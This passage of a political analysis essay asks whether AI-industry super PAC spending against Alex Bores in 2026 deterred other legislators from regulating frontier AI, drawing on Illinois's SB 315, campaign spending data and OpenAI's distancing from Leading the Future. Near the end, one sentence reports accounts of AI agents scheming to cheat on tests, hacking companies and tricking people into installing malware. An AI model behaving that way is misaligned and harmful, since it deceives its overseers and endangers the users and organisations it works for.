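Bores lost, and Wiener and Rutinel won. These results are almost no evidence of whether writing an AI bill helps a candidate, because two wins out of three are fairly likely whether it helps, hurts or makes no difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the three would have had an even chance without a bill. If writing one made no difference, exactly two of them would win 37.5% of the time. If it raised each candidate's chance to 60%, exactly two would win 43% of the time, and if it cut the chance to 40%, 29% of the time.

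The actual candidates didn't have equal chances, and their races differed in almost every other way. Bores faced a co-sponsor of his own bill, and Wiener was already a citywide figure. Rutinel ran as a Latino in a heavily Latino swing district, and the law he was known for dealt with a different problem and no longer existed. It would be a mistake to count his win and Wiener's as two trials of the same experiment.

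Leading the Future attacked only Bores, and only Bores lost, but a single case that the network itself chose is weak evidence that the attacks caused his loss. Rutinel's race shows that a bill author without Wiener's reputation can win comfortably when the industry stays out, though not how he would have done against $8 million of attack ads. Ads that mentioned his AI law accounted for at most about a sixth of the outside money spent to help him.

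## Did the spending frighten other politicians away from AI regulation?

Leading the Future could have achieved its goal without changing any votes in Manhattan, if what happened to Alex Bores discouraged legislators elsewhere from regulating AI. Molly White made this point in Michigan Public's article on the eve of the primary, saying that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates.

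If the spending frightened other politicians, fewer legislators should have sponsored frontier AI bills after the primary, the bills should have become less strict, and candidates should have avoided the subject. A drop in sponsors is the hardest of these to detect, because legislators rarely announce that they have abandoned an idea for a bill, and most state legislatures had finished their 2026 sessions by the time Bores lost on June 23. The evidence on the content of bills and on what candidates said is better. Some of it dates from before the primary, because the group had been threatening bill authors since November 2025.

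### Illinois passed a stronger law

The best evidence that the spending did not deter other politicians comes from Illinois. The state Senate passed a frontier AI bill, SB 315, by 52 votes to 5 on May 24, and the House passed it 110–0, according to Tech Jack Solutions. By then, the threat against Bores had been public for six months. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, less than two weeks after Bores lost.

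The law is tougher than its predecessors in California and New York in one important way, because it requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Wiener and Bores had each dropped outside audits from their own bills. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a national standard driven by the states. Leading the Future's founders had asked for nearly the opposite.

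But voting for SB 315 took less courage than those margins suggest, because OpenAI had endorsed it. Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit, also endorsed it after it passed. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, still opposed the bill, so the industry was divided. The unanimous House vote shows that legislators would support a strict bill when part of the industry accepted it, but they might not have defied a united industry.

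The threat was also aimed mainly at bill authors, and most of the people who voted for SB 315 had not written it. The authors themselves kept speaking out. On September 3, the lead sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to do far more than those laws require. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), by Bores, Wiener, Andrew Gounardes and the Illinois legislators Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen, called on the leading developers to negotiate a framework, verifiable by outsiders, for pacing their work until progress on safety had overtaken the race to build more capable systems.

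Wiener signed the statement two months before his own election. Still, these five were among the legislators least likely to back down, since they had already written their laws and faced whatever opposition those laws drew. Bores had also already lost his race. The statement can't show how that race affected someone who was still deciding whether to write a first bill.

Michigan and Massachusetts were each considering a frontier AI bill too, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. But those bills were already under way when Bores lost, so they don't show that legislators would have started them after his defeat.

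Brad Carson of the Public First network told CNBC in July that he was seeing more AI bills in Congress and more discussion of them. Some Democrats were willing to accept federal limits on state AI laws, but they had taken that position before the primary. Representatives Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California supported a draft federal bill that combined preemption with new duties for developers. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would have required a form of third-party audit, and the House Democrats' AI commission opposed it within hours of its release. The two sides seem to have disagreed over who should regulate AI, and neither was avoiding the issue.

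### Candidates kept talking about AI

After beating Bores, Micah Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI agenda. Wiener made AI a central subject of his October debate with Connie Chan. The Republican incumbent running against Manny Rutinel in Colorado also claimed to support AI guardrails. In the week of the New York primary, Axios concluded that challenging the AI industry wasn't "proving politically toxic". One of its examples was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who won his state Senate race after criticising AI super PAC money.

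Leading the Future's support didn't stop Byron Donalds, the Republican favourite for governor of Florida, from backing regulation. The group pledged $5 million to help him, according to Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*. Donalds then announced federal legislation to regulate data centres and signalled support for a proposed state AI bill of rights. The Public First network also ran advertisements for him because he seemed to oppose preemption.

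Some activists tried to make accepting the group's help a liability. QuitGPT's advocacy campaign, *Bleeding the Future*, says it assembled more than 50 organisations, including Indivisible and End Citizens United, to ask politicians to pledge to reject Leading the Future's money. The list doesn't show how many candidates agreed. But Democrats were now under pressure from their own side to keep away from the super PAC, which suggests they were not mostly afraid of offending it.

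Talking about AI is much safer politically than writing a law on it. A candidate can promise guardrails without naming a company or a penalty, and even Leading the Future said it wanted guardrails. Candidates' speeches are good evidence that the spending didn't drive AI out of politics, but they don't show whether ambitious legislators became less willing to lead an AI bill, which was the aim of the attack on Bores.

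### Neither side got the victory it wanted

Before the primary, White predicted that whichever side won would make use of its victory. Leading the Future said very little after the vote, though a group trying to frighten other legislators had good reason to use the win. Politico reported that the group's election-night statement didn't mention Bores by name. Two days after the vote, the group announced $600,000 for Jay Feely, a Republican in a competitive House primary in Arizona.

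A person familiar with the group's strategy told Politico anonymously that the group was unlikely to run another negative campaign like the one against Bores. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress separately told Rogelberg that it was "hard to see another battle like this particular one on the horizon".

If legislators believed this, the threat had lost most of its power to deter them within days of succeeding. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI went further and told Politico that Leading the Future left the race "not a particularly imposing force". He wanted politicians to believe that, and his comment may have helped persuade them.

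Carson claimed that his side's fundraising had turned a "tactical defeat" into a "strategic victory." Kovacevich dismissed this as spin, telling Politico, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." He told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it elected a vocal champion of AI regulation, and now it couldn't.

Kovacevich is right about what Public First wanted, but Carson's point about money matters more for deterrence. A legislator deciding whether to write a bill has to consider both how bad an attack would be and how much help would follow. Bores got more than $2 in support for every dollar Leading the Future spent against him. He still lost, so a cautious legislator might conclude that even generous help isn't enough. But he lost by just 4,303 votes to a candidate backed by the governor, the departing congressman and Michael Bloomberg, which might encourage a bolder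 legislator.

Dean Ball, who saw a case for backing Bores over the pro-moratorium Lasher, also hoped that "the AI-optimist side of this gets its act together." His complaint makes sense if the donors wanted a friendlier member in that one seat, but Lasher's views hardly mattered if they wanted to punish Bores for his AI bill. Still, donors who expected a friendlier Congress for their $8 million got very little, and they might not want to pay for another campaign to punish a bill's author.

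### The money after June

Leading the Future could easily have afforded another attack. Axios reported that its main super PAC had $31.5 million at the end of June, after giving $10 million each to Think Big and its Republican counterpart, American Mission. The Public First network's three super PACs had about $2.1 million in total, although its nonprofit could send them more.

Organisers of that nonprofit, Public First Action, said it had raised $20 million in the last ten days of June and credited a backlash against the industry's attacks, according to Axios. That period seems to have begun just before the vote, so some donors may have been trying to save Bores rather than reacting to his defeat. Carson promised in the announcement that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". In July the group said it would spend $15 million to help a dozen Republican members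 of Congress. In October it reportedly put another $3 million into Wiener's race.

Leading the Future became much more cautious. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on all its general-election races and held $34 million across its network, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's analysis. It had spent more than $7.4 million on the campaign against Bores alone. Stan reports that it ultimately spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left.

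Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, while $50.7 million had gone to primaries. He took this as a sign that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

That may be true, but the 5% figure doesn't prove it. In a safe seat the real contest is the primary, and Sledge found that most of the primary money went to races where the outcome was in doubt. A group that wants allies in both parties also has good reason to avoid races between a Democrat and a Republican, since helping one party's candidate angers the other party. Most of the candidates Leading the Future backed were always likely to win, so their record reflects its choice of candidates more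 than the effect of its money. By the end of June, 25 of the 28 had won their primaries and only one had lost.

Democratic state legislators may have had more reason to worry about Meta than about Leading the Future. Jenkins counted 18 state legislative candidates that Leading the Future had endorsed by August, all of them Republicans. Meta had put far more into state politics. Its super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates, and it had joined Google to create a $10 million group for California legislative races. These groups could spend money in a legislator's next re-election race, whereas Leading the Future began attacking Bores only when he ran for Congress.

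### AI money in the competitive races

White's widely quoted total of $250 million for the 2026 elections combines crypto and AI spending, so it is a poor guide to what AI money did. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts crypto's share at $170 million, and Stan gives $79 million for AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. More than a quarter of the AI total went into the fight over Bores. The crypto industry spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone and failed to stop Sherrod Brown from returning.

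On the morning after the election, White counted twelve competitive races, including nine with AI money. The table uses White's figures except for South Carolina, where Stan's total is about $700,000 higher. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group.

| Race | AI group | Spending | Result for the group's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's network | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
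| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | AI groups, including Alliance for a Better Future | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First network | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Lost in November |
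| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 against Buckhout | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First network | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First super PAC | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Won |

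The pro-safety groups did better than the others, but party explains most of the difference. Every losing candidate in the table was a Republican, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. Public First's network supports AI safeguards, but the Republican it backed in Alabama also lost. In the two races where pro-safety groups spent against a Republican, the Democrat won.

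The South Carolina race came closest to being a fight over AI. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. The industry's money may have helped make the attack believable, though the slogan was about data centres, not frontier safety.

These losses matter for deterrence because a super PAC's power to threaten politicians depends on its reputation. Fairshake frightened politicians after 2024 partly because several well-known crypto critics had lost. In 2026, Bores was still the candidate Leading the Future could most plausibly claim to have defeated, and by November legislators could also see that Wiener and Rutinel, whom it hadn't attacked, were going to Congress.

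### OpenAI keeps its distance

OpenAI began distancing itself from Leading the Future before voting began in New York. On June 1 the company wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that no outside political group spoke for it. It said it had given nothing to any super PAC and that its president, Greg Brockman, had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity. It also criticised astroturfing, the practice of disguising paid campaigns as grassroots ones. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X.

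Employees had pushed for the statement. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May at which they pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to explain OpenAI's links to Leading the Future. It also casts doubt on how separate the two were. Nathan Leamer, who ran Build American AI, had told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project, and later that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future and OpenAI both denied that OpenAI had provided any money. Leamer may have meant Brockman, but the remark is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that it had no visibility into Leading the Future's operations.

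OpenAI changed its policies as well as its public relations. It dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, in favour of SB 315. It suggested that the Illinois, New York and California laws could serve as models for federal legislation, which Lehane called "reverse federalism". Politico reported that the company also supported mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models. OpenAI (2026) published a broader policy agenda on June 3, but principles such as "universal prosperity" commit the company to much less than endorsing a particular bill does.

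Leading the Future moved in the same direction. Although it was formed to discourage state AI laws, it endorsed the amended RAISE Act while still spending millions against the man who wrote it. The group gave up little by endorsing the law, because Hochul had already signed it and removed its strictest provision. Even so, legislators could reasonably wonder what would lead the group to campaign against them.

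Brockman withdrew more gradually. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that he and his wife had promised $50 million and given half of it. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that he told staff he had no plans to give the rest and called it "so much of a distraction". *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the pressure from staff, using internal Slack messages. In the same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

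Losing Brockman was serious because the group had so few large donors. The main super PAC had received $75.8 million by the end of June, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each, the Brockmans had given $25 million together, and everyone else had given less than $1 million. The super PAC reported no donations from July to September. It could still pay for another campaign as large as the one against Bores, but it depended heavily on Andreessen and Horowitz to pay for several.

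Carson told Politico that pressure from his network had caused OpenAI to distance itself. The timing is compatible with that, since Public First had been fighting Leading the Future for months by June. But pressure from employees is much better documented, and some of their complaints were about OpenAI's own policies, not Bores. The June 1 statement can't have been a response to Bores's defeat, because he was still campaigning.

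### What else changed in 2026

The politics of AI were changing for reasons much larger than one House primary. When Leading the Future targeted Bores in November 2025, the Trump administration and the leading AI companies largely agreed that the industry should face few rules. Politico reported that by June the White House was taking more interest in regulating frontier models. In October, its new Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks, including loss of control over models, and ordered work on an incident reporting system, according to Hashim and Irwin. There is no sign that Bores's race contributed to this shift.

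Developments in AI also gave legislators new reasons to act. In their September statement, Bores and colleagues cited recent reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. They didn't mention super PACs or the primary. Carson had an incentive to credit his own network for the new interest in Congress, but he told CNBC that this interest had grown as people worried about powerful models such as Anthropic's Mythos and Claude Fable.

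Bores still gives his race some of the credit. He told Jenkins that the result showed an issue people had viewed as "minor or latent" was "actually at the forefront". He is not a neutral judge, but the fight did put AI regulation on television in Manhattan for months and drew reporters and donors to the subject. It probably sped up a change that the incidents and the shift in Washington would have caused anyway.

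Those larger forces could also hide deterrence, which makes it hard to rule out. Suppose ten legislators would have written frontier bills next year if Bores had never run and nothing alarming had happened. If alarming incidents persuade six more to write one and fear of a super PAC puts off three, the total rises to thirteen, and it looks as if nobody was deterred.

So far there is no good evidence that the spending reduced the number of sponsors or softened their bills, and plenty that candidates kept talking about AI. New York may be an exception, since Hochul weakened the RAISE Act after the November pledge, but she also had California's milder law to copy. The state sessions that begin in January 2027 will be a better test, and who writes the bills may matter more than how many there are. If legislators who plan to run for Congress only co-sponsor bills and let colleagues who don't plan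 to run write them, the attack on Bores will have worked at least in part.
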